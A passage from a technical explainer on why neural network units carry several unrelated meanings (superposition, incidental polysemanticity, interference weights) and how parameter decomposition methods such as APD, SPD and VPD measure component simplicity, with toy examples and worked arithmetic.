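| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The code recovers either feature perfectly when it occurs alone and loses both when they occur together. That happens with probability $p^2$, so the average error is $2p^2$. The alternative is to store the bracket alone and always read out 0 for the name, which costs an average of $p$. Sharing is better if

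$$2p^2 < p, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p < \tfrac12.$$

For features that each occur 1% of the time, sharing costs 0.0002 and dropping one costs 0.01, fifty times as much.

The threshold of one half depends on the readout. If a bias lets the network guess the average $p$ for the dropped feature instead of 0, the loss from dropping falls to $p(1-p)$, and sharing with the readout above is better only when $p$ is below one third. Improving the readout of the shared number as well makes sharing more favorable again, and with the best possible readout sharing is never worse than dropping. For rare features, sharing is better with any of these readouts.

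The readout's nonlinearity does matter. The best linear readout of the shared number leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are, because any linear readout that increases for brackets must decrease for names. A subcomponent is linear up to its output, so it can carry both features but can't separate them. If the network does treat brackets and names differently, a later nonlinear step must separate them.

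The example also suggests which features a network will store together. If brackets and names never occur at the same position, the shared code makes no errors. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training networks on features that excluded each other and on features that came in bundles. The networks tended to place mutually exclusive features opposite each other, and put bundled features at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. Unrelated things seldom occur together, so a pair such as code punctuation and women's names is roughly what we should expect, even if it looks absurd to an interpreter.

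How rare features must be for sharing to help depends on the loss. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, also from 2022, studied a simpler quadratic model in which, as Shi and colleagues explain, important features get a dimension each, unimportant ones get none, and those in between can share. In this model, sharing helps only if a feature's kurtosis, which measures how much of its variation comes from rare large values, exceeds that of the bell curve. An on-off feature meets this condition if it is on less than about 21% or more than about 79% of the time.

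In 2022, Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". There is now some indirect evidence from a 2025 study by Liu and others, as described by Shi and colleagues. In a toy model with strong superposition, loss fell in inverse proportion to the network's width. For open-weight language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, where exact inverse proportion would give 1. The match is encouraging, but other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent, and Liu and others examined the geometry only at the models' output end.

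### Sharing by accident

Superposition explains why unrelated meanings share a component when a network lacks room to represent them separately. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incidental polysemanticity* that meanings can also share a neuron when the network has more than enough neurons to represent each one separately.

Their network resembles the one above, with $n$ features and $m$ neurons, but it has no biases and $m$ is at least as large as $n$. Every training input contains exactly one feature. The loss includes an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each neuron's activation and so favours using few neurons at a time.

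At the start of training, each feature has a small random weight to every neuron. The pressure to reconstruct the feature makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all weights by the same amount. Weights above a threshold therefore grow and those below it shrink. The threshold rises during training until only one weight remains and a single neuron represents the feature, usually the neuron that had the largest initial weight.

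Two features can have the same winner. If their weights to that neuron have the same sign, each feature triggers the readout of the other, and the resulting error soon drives at least one of them off the neuron. If the weights have opposite signs, the ReLU removes the interference, nothing pushes the features apart, and the neuron keeps both. Any two features have the same winner with probability $1/m$, and half of these collisions have opposite signs. With $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, the expected number of shared neurons is about

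$$\frac{n^2}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac12 = \frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the number of shared neurons followed this formula fairly accurately. The formula gives 64 shared neurons for the smallest network and 4 for the largest, which has sixteen neurons per feature. The expected number falls below one only when the network has more than 16,000 neurons. Each shared neuron is bisemantic in the strict sense, with one feature on the positive side and one on the negative.

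Adding neurons is therefore an inefficient remedy. Since the sharing results from the starting weights and the course of training, Lecomte and colleagues suggest a more efficient one, which they did not test: duplicate a shared neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies to keep the network's output the same, add a little noise to the incoming weights, and train for a few more steps. Each copy might then take over one feature. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* gives some reason to think that such interventions can work. In its networks, starting with negative biases made a large share of the neurons monosemantic without increasing the loss, even with fewer neurons than features.

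The weak point is the training data, because an antipodal pair does harm only when both features occur together, and in these inputs they never do. A commenter on the original post predicted that if features could co-occur, the number of shared neurons would fall sharply, perhaps to zero. The reply was that most unrelated features rarely co-occur in practice either, though the group agreed that this needed testing. Both points seem fair. Two independent features that each occur once in a thousand inputs occur together once in a million, so there is some pressure to separate them, but it is very weak.

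The L1 penalty is also unusual in practice, but noise in the neurons' activations has the same effect, according to the group's workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024). *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes a related hypothesis about dropout, a common technique that switches off random neurons during training. Under this hypothesis, dropout encourages a network to spread each feature over several neurons as a backup, and neurons that back up several features have several meanings.

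### Several meanings without superposition

Both explanations assume that features compete for neurons, but a neuron can also have several meanings because the features' directions don't line up with the neurons. Suppose two features each have their own neuron, and the arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees. The first feature now has the activations (0.71, 0.71) and the second (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron is positive for one feature and negative for the other, and the second responds equally to both. The two directions are still at right angles, and rotating back recovers both features. Shi and colleagues use a similar example to argue that superposition should be defined by the directions of features and how well one can recover them, since the responses of single neurons depend on the choice of axes.

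Some representations don't give each feature a single direction. A network might use a nonlinear code, in which meaning depends on an activation's size as well as its direction, or it might memorise data in something closer to a lookup table, where no individual neuron has a meaning. The computation may also require neurons to mix features. For example, networks that learn to add numbers on a clock face use products of cosines of the two inputs. A neuron that holds part of such a product is hard to interpret on its own, although the layer as a whole has a simple description.

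Sometimes a unit's meanings seem unrelated only because the interpreter doesn't see what they have in common. A unit that tracked the entropy of a physical system would respond to heating and to the mixing of gases, and someone who had never studied thermodynamics would call it polysemantic. A neuron that responds to "bank" in passages about lending and about rivers may simply detect the word. Apparent meanings can also be misleading. In a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and others that Shi and colleagues cite, the examples that most strongly activated random directions showed a coherent pattern about as often as those that most strongly activated trained neurons.

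If the features are only rotated, a change of axes is enough to separate them, and the interpreter needs no more units than dimensions. Under superposition, no rotation can separate them, and the interpreter needs more units than dimensions, as in sparse autoencoders or VPD. Success with such a method doesn't show that the features are in superposition, because dictionary methods can find interpretable features even without it, as Barez and colleagues point out. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the mixed neurons of a trained model. Superposition remains the usual working assumption, and it is probably reasonable for language models, which have far more to represent than they have dimensions.

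### From storing features to computing with them

Subcomponents are pieces of weights, so we need to know whether unrelated computations share weights, as well as whether unrelated features share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute values of many sparse inputs. The obvious method uses two neurons per input, one for each sign, but the network used fewer by sharing neurons between inputs.

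Shi and colleagues review two theoretical papers from 2024 on how far this can go. In one of them, Hänni and others showed that one layer can compute whether both members of a pair of features are present, for every possible pair at once. Each neuron connects to a random selection of features and has a bias of −1, so it activates only if at least two of them are present. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both members of a pair indicates whether both are present. Every neuron therefore contributes to many unrelated answers, and the errors stay small because few features are present at a time. The construction proves that this is possible but isn't a practical design, because its guarantee involves the eighth power of a logarithm, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

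Adler and Shavit found that computing with features requires a much wider network than storing them. The number of sparse features that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width $m$. But if a network of fixed depth and numerical precision must be able to carry out any selection of such pair computations, depending on how its weights are set, the number of computations can grow only about as fast as $m^2/\log m$, because an $m$ by $m$ matrix has only $m^2$ weights to specify them. This limit applies to whole families of tasks, and a network built for one particular task may need less width.

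Neither result shows that ordinary training finds such solutions, and the best-known example has turned out to be misleading. The paper that introduced APD in 2025 included a toy model that seemed to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs using only 50 neurons. A network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest has an average loss of about 0.083 per input, and the toy model's loss was lower. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to the model's fixed random embedding, which slightly mixed the inputs and so, in effect, unintentionally added a small linear task to the intended one. When they removed the mixing, the model no longer beat 0.083 on sparse inputs. When they took a model trained with mixing and trained it further on data without it, its loss immediately rose to that level.

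Shi and colleagues summarise a 2026 follow-up by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who repeated the clean task with a different loss. With squared error, the network again handled half the inputs and ignored the others. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalises a few large errors more than many small ones, it handled all 100. Each input used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron responded to ten to twelve inputs. In every pair of inputs they tested, copying one input's activation pattern onto the other's neurons moved the strongest output accordingly. Training can therefore produce shared computation, but in this task it depended on the loss. Language models are trained with yet another loss, so it is hard to say which result is the better guide to them.

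### Interference weights

Sharing also creates connections that serve no purpose. In the one-number example, the network multiplies its inputs by $W$ and then by $W^\top$, which together make

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two entries of 1 connect each feature to its own readout. The entries of −1 connect brackets to the readout for names and names to the readout for brackets. They are just as large in magnitude, but they don't help with anything, and they cause the error when both features occur.

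*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, calls such entries interference weights and considers two definitions. Under the first, interference is the difference between the network's effective connections and those it would have had without the bottleneck. Under the second, a connection is interference if removing it on its own doesn't raise the loss.

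Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, each from a different random start, and compared them. The useful connections were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more elaborate network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interfering connections overlapped in size, so ignoring the small ones would not have separated the two kinds. They ask readers to treat all this as preliminary.

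Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) moved from toy data to real text in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a more interpretable stand-in that computes the same step from a dictionary of 4,096 features. They then multiplied out the matrices between tokens, positions, features and predictions, which gave about 331 million virtual weights, one for each connection.

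For example, to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict the final "E" after "IN". On the direct path from input to output, the largest virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions". Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this weight can only make predictions worse, though other paths usually outweigh it. An interpreter who looked only at the weights would wrongly conclude that "IN" and "utions" are related.

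Turner and colleagues sorted the connections by estimating how much each one changes the model's predictions, which they call its effectiveness. For a sample, they also measured whether each connection is helpful, meaning that removing it raises the loss. Connections with large weights were often ineffective. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. The most effective connections were almost all helpful, but so were 47.6% of the 7,765 sampled connections, at least slightly and on average. If about half of all 331 million connections are helpful, they far outnumber the original model's parameters, so filtering out interference still left a network too large for anyone to read in full. Turner and colleagues suspect that the solution is a better set of units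 rather than a better filter.

They add in a footnote that decompositions such as APD and VPD will show similar interference. If the write direction of one subcomponent happens to overlap with the read direction of a later one, multiplying the two gives a connection, whether or not the network uses it. An interpreter could easily mistake an unused connection for a second meaning. A bisemantic subcomponent, by contrast, does two useful jobs, so removing it should raise the loss on both kinds of text.

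### A weight that two features share

An appendix by Olah and colleagues gives the simplest case of one weight doing two useful jobs. Suppose a network must double each of two features, and it stores them in one number as an antipodal pair, with one feature positive and the other negative. A single weight of 2 doubles both, since it turns 1 into 2 and −1 into −2.

This is awkward for parameter decomposition. A part that doubles the first feature needs a weight of 2, and so does a part that doubles the second, but the two parts would add up to 4. Olah and colleagues suspect that when a network packs circuits together, each weight is often closer to the largest value any one circuit needs than to the sum of those values. They concede that the shared weight here could be treated as a single component. That component would be bisemantic and would describe the network accurately. If the two features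 lay at some other angle, they would only partly share the weight, and a single component would fit less well.

More dimensions don't remove the difficulty. If two features point in exactly opposite directions, their inner products with any read direction are equal in size and opposite in sign. A subcomponent therefore can't respond to one and ignore the other unless its read direction also picks up another feature that distinguishes the inputs. For example, if the "code" feature has its own direction, a read direction that also measures whether the text is code could respond to the brackets and give zero for the names.

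## How did the first parameter decomposition methods measure simplicity?

Whether a weight that serves two features counts as one component or two depends on how much a decomposition lets a single component contain. Without a limit, as Bushnaq and colleagues remark in the VPD paper, one could call the whole model a single component and declare the work finished. This component would match the original weights exactly, and every input would need only one component, the fewest possible, but the decomposition would explain nothing. A decomposition method therefore needs a simplicity condition that penalizes large components more than small ones.

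APD, from January 2025, penalises the rank of its components. SPD, from June 2025, allows only rank-one pieces.

### The shortest description

According to the principle of minimum description length, the best account of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) apply this principle to the components a network uses on each input. They look for a set of components that adds up to the original weights and gives the shortest description of the components used, averaged over the training data.

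Suppose we had to report which components mattered on an input, and by how much. If there are $C$ components and each measure of importance takes $\alpha$ bits, a complete list takes $C\alpha$ bits. If most components are inactive, listing only the active ones is shorter, even though each needs another $\log_2 C$ bits to identify it. With 1,024 components and 8 bits per measure, the complete list takes 8,192 bits, while a list of five active components takes 5 × (10 + 8) = 90 bits.

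Braun and colleagues treat a component of higher rank as a bundle of rank-one pieces that share one identifying number but have separate measures of importance. The description length for an input $x$ is then

$$L(x) = \sum_{c \text{ active on } x} \left( \log_2 C + \alpha R_c \right),$$

where $R_c$ is the rank of component $c$, added up over all its matrices.

This formula determines when two pieces should be merged. In the example, two separate rank-one pieces take 18 bits each when active, while a merged rank-two component takes 26 bits whenever either piece is needed. Merging therefore saves 10 bits on inputs that use both pieces and wastes 8 on inputs that use only one. It reduces the total if more than four inputs use both pieces for every five that use only one. The number $\alpha$ controls how finely the network is divided. If it is zero, merging never wastes bits, and all the components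 merge into the original network. As $\alpha$ grows, the components split until each has rank one.

The weakest step is multiplying $\alpha$ by the rank. In the comments on Apollo Research's announcement of APD, a reader objected that the method computes one importance for a whole component, so one number should be enough whatever its rank. One of the developers replied that the idea was to report a separate importance for each rank-one piece, but conceded that this part of the mathematics was unsatisfying because it was unclear how anyone would use the separate numbers. The objection seems right. Description length gives a good reason to use few components per input, but the rank penalty requires a further assumption about what makes a component simple.

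### How APD chooses the active components

An APD component is a full-size copy of the network's set of weight matrices, with its own values, so it can span several layers. Gradient descent adjusts all the components together under three losses. One of these, the faithfulness loss, is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.

The minimality loss takes two passes through the network. In the first, APD runs the original network and estimates how much each component matters, using a gradient attribution:

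$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d} \sum_{o=1}^{d} \left( \sum_i \frac{\partial f_o(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\, P_{c,i} \right)^2}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is one of the network's weights, $P_{c,i}$ is component $c$'s share of that weight, and $f_o$ is one of the network's $d$ outputs. The inner sum estimates how much removing the component would change that output, assuming the slope for a tiny change stays constant until the component is completely removed. The rest of the formula averages this over the outputs.

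APD then keeps the components with the highest attributions and runs the network again with only those. The minimality loss is the difference between the outputs of the two passes. The researcher has to choose a number $k$ in advance, and APD keeps an average of $k$ components per input across each batch.

The second pass completely removes all the other components at the same time. Braun and colleagues define an inactive component more strictly, as one that can be removed partly and in any combination with others, but they did not train for this. They only tested this after training, by removing random sets of components from two of their toy models.

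### The penalty on singular values

Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices whose read directions are at right angles to one another, and whose write directions are too. The sizes of these rank-one matrices are the singular values of the original matrix, and its rank is the number of singular values above zero. Gradient descent can't reduce such a count directly, so APD's simplicity loss adds up powers of the singular values instead:

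$$L_{\text{simplicity}}(x) = \sum_{c \text{ active on } x} \; \sum_{l,\,m} \lambda_{c,l,m}^{\,p}$$

The number $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ is the $m$-th singular value of component $c$'s matrix in layer $l$, and $p$ is at most 1. Take this small matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = 3 \cdot \frac12 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 1 \cdot \frac12 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

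Both matrices on the right, including the factor of one half, have size 1, so the singular values are 3 and 1. The squares of the original matrix's entries add up to 10. A rank-one matrix with the same total has a single singular value of √10, or about 3.16. The penalty on the two matrices depends on $p$:

| Exponent $p$ | Singular values 3 and 1 | Single singular value 3.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
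| 1 | 4 | 3.16 |
| 0.9 | 3.69 | 2.82 |
| 0.5 | 2.73 | 1.78 |
| Close to 0 | 2 | 1 |

With an exponent of 2, the penalty measures only overall size, so they receive the same penalty. With an exponent of 1 or less, the rank-one matrix has the lower penalty, and as the exponent approaches 0, the penalty approaches the rank. A small exponent also puts the most pressure on the smallest singular values. At 0.5, a small reduction in a singular value of 0.01 lowers the penalty about 17 times as much as the same reduction in one of 3, so small singular values tend to shrink to zero while large ones remain. Braun and colleagues used exponents of 0.9 and 1, which spread the pressure more evenly.

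Splitting the matrix can also lower the loss, because only active components count. Suppose half of all inputs lie along the direction (1, 1) and need only the first of the two pieces, while the other half lie along (1, −1) and need only the second. With an exponent of 0.9, the penalty for the whole matrix is 3.69 on every input. If the pieces are separate components, the penalty is 2.69 on the first half and 1 on the second, an average of 1.84. If every input needed both pieces, splitting would not lower the penalty and would take up two of the $k$ places instead of one.

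### What APD found in toy models

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks for which they thought they knew the right answer. One was Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition, in which each feature has its own column of the matrix $W$. A correct decomposition should have one rank-one component per column. Singular value decomposition can't produce that many components, because it never yields more than the matrix's rank.

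APD succeeded on a small model with 5 features in 2 dimensions and a larger one with 40 features in 10. The columns of its components pointed in almost the same directions as the original columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 in the small model and 0.996 in the larger one, where 1 means identical directions. But they were only 89% and 94% as long as the originals. The researchers attribute this shrinkage to a conflict between the simplicity loss, which falls whenever a component gets smaller, and the need to reproduce the network's output.

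The compressed-computation model has 100 inputs but only 50 neurons. Each input is zero 99% of the time, and the model has to output each input plus its ReLU. Starting with 130 components, APD found one for each of the 100 computations, and each used roughly the same neurons as the original network did for that computation. Removing a random half of the components hardly changed the output if the components for the active inputs were kept, but caused a large error if they were among those removed.

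Some components, though, did most of the computation for one input and part of the computation for a second, so removing them did harm whenever the second input was active. The choice of $k$, which limits the number of active components, made this hard to fix. On average, one of the 100 inputs is active at a time. With $k$ at 1.28, the limit nearly always allowed at least one component per active input, but APD used the spare capacity to spread some computations over several components. With $k$ at 1, this happened less, but more components were bisemantic, carrying out two computations in full. The limit encouraged this because roughly half of all batches now had more active inputs than allowed components, and a component that handles two inputs counts only once toward the limit when both occur together.

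Braun and colleagues then divided the 50 neurons between two layers and started with 200 components. APD found components that spanned both layers, but more of them were mixed than before. The mixing stopped when they restricted every component to rank one in each layer. They explain that a rank-one component could not fully carry out two computations, because that would take a matrix of higher rank. This is true of their toy model, but not of every network.

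They also built a two-layer network by hand, with ten neurons for each of four curves. In a run they describe as cherry-picked from many, each component captured mostly one curve, but some components absorbed weights that belonged to others. Apollo Research called the optimisation "painfully brittle" in its announcement because good results often required a lot of tuning.

### SPD's fixed rank

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, identify three faults in APD: its components take too much memory, its results depend on a value of $k$ that nobody would know in advance for a real model, and gradient attributions are often poor estimates of the effect of removing a component.

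SPD solves the memory problem by using rank-one matrices, each confined to a single weight matrix. The language model that VPD later decomposed has about 28 million weights outside the token table, so a thousand full-size components would require storing about 28 billion numbers. All 38,912 rank-one subcomponents together require fewer than 150 million.

SPD replaced $k$ and the attributions with the causal importances and random masks that VPD still uses. In SPD, each subcomponent has its own tiny network to predict its causal importance from a single number, the inner product of the input with the subcomponent's read direction. This works for toy models but less well for text. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example of a sentence that mentions a river bank and then a bank manager. If both occurrences of "bank" have the same representation, the network must give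 them the same causal importance, even though the second matters more for predicting what follows "manager". VPD's shared network doesn't have this limitation.

SPD also drops the simplicity loss, since every subcomponent already has rank one, the lowest possible. This leaves one fewer setting to tune and removes the cause of the shrinkage. SPD's importance loss penalizes each subcomponent by how necessary it is, regardless of its size, so nothing pushes the weights towards zero. The causal importances can still shrink, but this does little harm, because an importance of 0.95 only means that the mask may fall as low as 0.95.

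SPD also trains more stably because it corrects almost every subcomponent on every input. APD corrects only the components selected for a batch, so a component that the attributions wrongly leave out can't improve.

The results on the toy model of superposition improved accordingly:

| Model and method | Similarity of direction | Length relative to original |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions, APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
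| 5 features in 2 dimensions, SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions, APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions, SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

SPD can't find a component of rank higher than one, or one that spans several matrices, in a single step, so someone has to work out afterwards which subcomponents belong together. This was easy in the toy models because the right answer was known.

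### What SPD found in toy models

A good method must also avoid splitting a mechanism that the network uses as a whole. The SPD paper tested this by inserting an identity matrix into the middle of the toy model of superposition. This matrix passes on every feature unchanged, so the network has no separate mechanism there for each feature. APD failed this test, but SPD passed it. In the model with 5 features and 2 dimensions, SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the identity matrix but used only two, the minimum for a matrix of rank two. In the larger model it used ten, again the minimum. In both models it still found one subcomponent per feature in the first matrix.

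For the compressed-computation model, SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per input. That matrix has a rank of at most 50, so SPD found more pieces than any ordinary factorisation could. But the run started with exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix, so it couldn't have found more. The two-layer version is better evidence, since it started with 400 and still ended with 100.

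The result was different for the matrix leading out of the neurons. SPD used 50 subcomponents for it, and a single active input made many of them important at once. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret them as one component of rank 50 that carries the neurons' output back as a whole. APD had split the same matrix into about 100 components, roughly one per input. The three SPD researchers, who had also helped write the APD paper, consider this split a mistake caused by a badly chosen $k$. They had not been sure beforehand which answer was correct, so this model was not quite the test case with a known answer that they wanted.

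SPD also handled a version with 102 inputs and 51 neurons in three layers, whereas APD had struggled with models deeper than two layers. SPD found 102 components for the computations, each spanning all three layers. Results for the deeper models varied with the random starting values. In the two-layer model, the subcomponents made the neurons' contributions slightly too large, for reasons the researchers did not understand.

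These successes are weaker evidence of shared computation than they first seemed, because Bhagat and colleagues found that the model mixed its inputs in an unintended way. Its neurons mostly followed the 50 strongest directions of that mixing. A network trained with fourth-power errors would be a better test. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) gives a simple three-parameter description of such a network and uses it to design equivalent networks by hand. Their loss was only 10% to 20% higher than the trained network's, so a decomposition could be checked against a much clearer answer.

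### False splitting

SPD still requires choosing a weight for the importance loss. When the weight was too low, a single input to the compressed-computation model made many subcomponents of the first matrix important, when one should have been enough. When it was too high, the second matrix split into about 100 subcomponents, roughly one per input. Many of these also had a small causal importance for other inputs. Their main importances fell far below 1, and reconstruction was poor.

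If the matrix acts as a whole, this splitting is the opposite error to a bisemantic subcomponent, because an interpreter would see 100 specialised mechanisms where the network has one general one. The result also looks much like APD's answer for the same matrix, so a neat set of specialised pieces is not enough to show that a decomposition is correct. In this case, poor reconstruction showed that the decomposition was wrong.

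The strong penalty was only part of the cause. SPD computed each causal importance with a function that, in theory, should turn every negative input into exactly zero. But such a function has zero gradient for negative inputs, so a subcomponent that landed there could stay switched off for good. The SPD group therefore gave the function a slight slope below zero. An input of −20 came out as −0.2, and the mask could then take any value between −0.2 and 1. The group thought this was safe because subtracting a little of a subcomponent that has no effect on the output should have no effect either.

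While developing VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues found that negative masks made training unstable. When they kept the masks at zero or above, the false splitting largely disappeared. They don't explain why, but it may be because a subcomponent with a negative mask subtracts what it would otherwise add, which could let surplus pieces partly cancel one another's effects instead of spoiling the output. VPD uses the slope only to calculate corrections that would raise a causal importance, so a subcomponent that is switched off can recover, but its mask never falls below zero.

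### Low rank as a measure of simplicity

APD and SPD both use low rank as a measure of a component's simplicity, but rank depends on how a network is divided into layers. If one network does a computation in one layer and another spreads it over two, the two-layer version can have a higher total rank. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that APD may therefore penalise the two-layer version more, although the algorithm is essentially the same. SPD has a similar bias, because a mechanism that spans two matrices needs at least two subcomponents, and the importance loss penalises both.

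Rank also describes only the matrix, while the computation includes the nonlinear steps that follow. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues call the rank constraint a proxy and write that nobody yet has a principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

Braun and colleagues relied on simplicity to keep unrelated concepts in separate components. They expected APD to favor a component that detects cats over one that detects both cats and cars, partly because the second would need the machinery for both. But a rank penalty discourages the combined component only if it has a higher rank, and a single rank-one matrix can sometimes perform two unrelated computations.

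## How can a single rank-one subcomponent hold two unrelated computations?

Two rank-one matrices usually add up to a matrix of rank two, which a single rank-one subcomponent can't represent. But Bushnaq and colleagues point out that several subcomponents that perform independent computations on different texts can sometimes add up to another rank-one matrix. The rank limit then doesn't keep those computations separate.

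### Adding two rank-one matrices

Suppose circuit A uses the rank-one matrix $U_A V_A^\top$ and circuit B uses $U_B V_B^\top$. If both write along the same line, so that $U_B = k U_A$ for some number $k$, the sum has a single write direction:

$$U_A V_A^\top + k\,U_A V_B^\top = U_A \left(V_A + k V_B\right)^\top$$

If both read along the same line, so that $V_B = k V_A$, the sum has a single read direction:

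$$U_A V_A^\top + k\,U_B V_A^\top = \left(U_A + k U_B\right) V_A^\top$$

The number $k$ can be negative, so opposite directions count as shared. If the circuits share neither line, their sum has rank two. Some input is perpendicular to $V_B$ but not to $V_A$, so its output lies along $U_A$. Another input produces an output along $U_B$, and a rank-one matrix can't produce outputs along two different lines.

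In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 in magnitude, so circuits seldom share a direction by chance. They do share one if both rely on the same single neuron. Each neuron corresponds to one entry of the output of the MLP's up matrix, so both circuits write in the same direction there, and they read in the same direction in the down matrix. A neuron with two unrelated meanings therefore allows the two circuits to be merged into one subcomponent in each matrix. If each circuit uses several neurons and only some of these overlap, the circuits can no longer be merged exactly.

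An approximate match can be enough. For example, the write directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) are about six degrees apart. Paired with the read directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), they form two rank-one matrices whose sum has rank two, but the best rank-one approximation accounts for 99.75% of the sum's total squared size. A decomposition could use that approximation and leave the small difference in the remainder $\Delta$.

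### One job on each side of zero

A made-up example shows how a subcomponent's job can depend on the sign of its activation. Suppose the input is (1, 0) at closing brackets and (0, −1) at women's names, and a subcomponent has read direction (1, 1) and unit write direction $w$. Its activation is +1 at a bracket and −1 at a name, so it outputs $w$ at brackets and $-w$ at names.

Later ReLU neurons can separate the two sides, just as two features can be read from one number, and feed them into unrelated circuits.

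The read direction splits into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1). If both halves keep the write direction $w$, their matrices add up to the original one. Their activations are:

| Input | Whole subcomponent | First half, reading (1, 0) | Second half, reading (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket (1, 0) | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Name (0, −1) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both at once (1, −1) | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The second half outputs nothing at a bracket, so removing all or part of it there changes nothing. The same is true of the first half at a name. Each half now responds to only one kind of input, and with only one sign.

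*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes a weight component by what it reads, when it takes part in the computation and what it writes. In these terms, the split keeps the same write direction but gives each job its own causal importance. Researchers can then see which job is needed at a given position, and edit one job without changing the other.

The arithmetic would be the same if (1, 0) stood for function words and (0, −1) for content words, and later layers used the activation as a single scale. A clean split therefore doesn't show that a subcomponent is bisemantic.

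The example may also help explain why Bushnaq and colleagues usually saw two jobs rather than three or four. A subcomponent's outputs all lie on one line, and a simple nonlinear step can separate the two sides of zero. To distinguish a third job, later layers would have to use the size of the output or other information at the same position.

### Inputs that are exact opposites

The split worked because the two inputs lay on different lines. If names instead had the input (−1, 0), the names and brackets inputs would be exact opposites, or an antipodal pair. Any read direction that gives zero for one would also give zero for the other, so dividing the read direction could not separate the two jobs.

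Inputs that are almost opposite can be separated on paper, but the halves become large. Let brackets be (1, 0) again, let names be (−1, 0.1), and let the subcomponent read (1, 0), so that its activations are again +1 and −1. The only split that works within these two dimensions is

$$(1, 0) = (1, 10) + (0, -10).$$

The first half gives 1 at brackets and 0 at names, and the second gives 0 at brackets and −1 at names. Both are about ten times as long as the original direction, and they largely cancel. On a third kind of text with the input (0, 1), the whole subcomponent gives 0, while the halves give 10 and −10. Removing either half could badly distort the output there, so both would count as needed on text that did not need the original subcomponent. Whether such a split is worthwhile depends on how often other text varies in the direction (0, 1).

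Real contexts also contain many different inputs, and a half can be removed exactly in a context only if it is perpendicular to all of them, so in practice splits are likely to be approximate.

Splitting the write direction can sometimes separate the two computations, even when their inputs are exact opposites. Suppose the subcomponent reads (1, 0) and writes (1, −1) into two neurons, each with a ReLU and no other input. At a bracket, with input (1, 0), the neurons receive 1 and −1 and output 1 and 0. At a name, with input (−1, 0), they receive −1 and 1 and output 0 and 1. The write direction splits into (1, 0) and (0, −1). Removing the second half at a bracket changes the second neuron's input from −1 to 0, but the ReLU outputs 0 either way. The same is true of the first half and the first neuron at a name, so each half can be removed in the other's context even though its activation there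 isn't zero.

This depends on a nonlinear step that discards the unwanted half. No split is possible if the opposite inputs must also share a single line of output, as when one weight doubles both features of an antipodal pair.

### The ping-pong construction

Bushnaq and colleagues use a hand-designed network as a clean theoretical example. In *Ping pong computation in superposition*, Gibson (2025) set out to pack many small circuits into one network without error, assuming that exactly one circuit runs at a time. The name comes from ping-pong buffers, a programming technique that moves data back and forth between two areas of memory.

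Each layer has $D$ memory neurons, divided into blocks of $d$ neurons. Every circuit has its own ordered pair of blocks, $(i, j)$. The network receives the circuit's input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, along with a code for block $i$ and a code for block $j$. It then works as follows:

1. The network loads $x$ into block $i$ and leaves the other blocks at zero.
2. The code for $j$ adds a huge negative bias to every block of the next layer except block $j$, so the ReLU sets all the others to zero.
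3. The code for $i$ supplies the bias that this circuit needs, and block $j$ ends up holding $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{ij}x + b_{ij})$.
4. In the next layer the blocks swap roles, and the result bounces from $j$ back to $i$ through a new set of weights.

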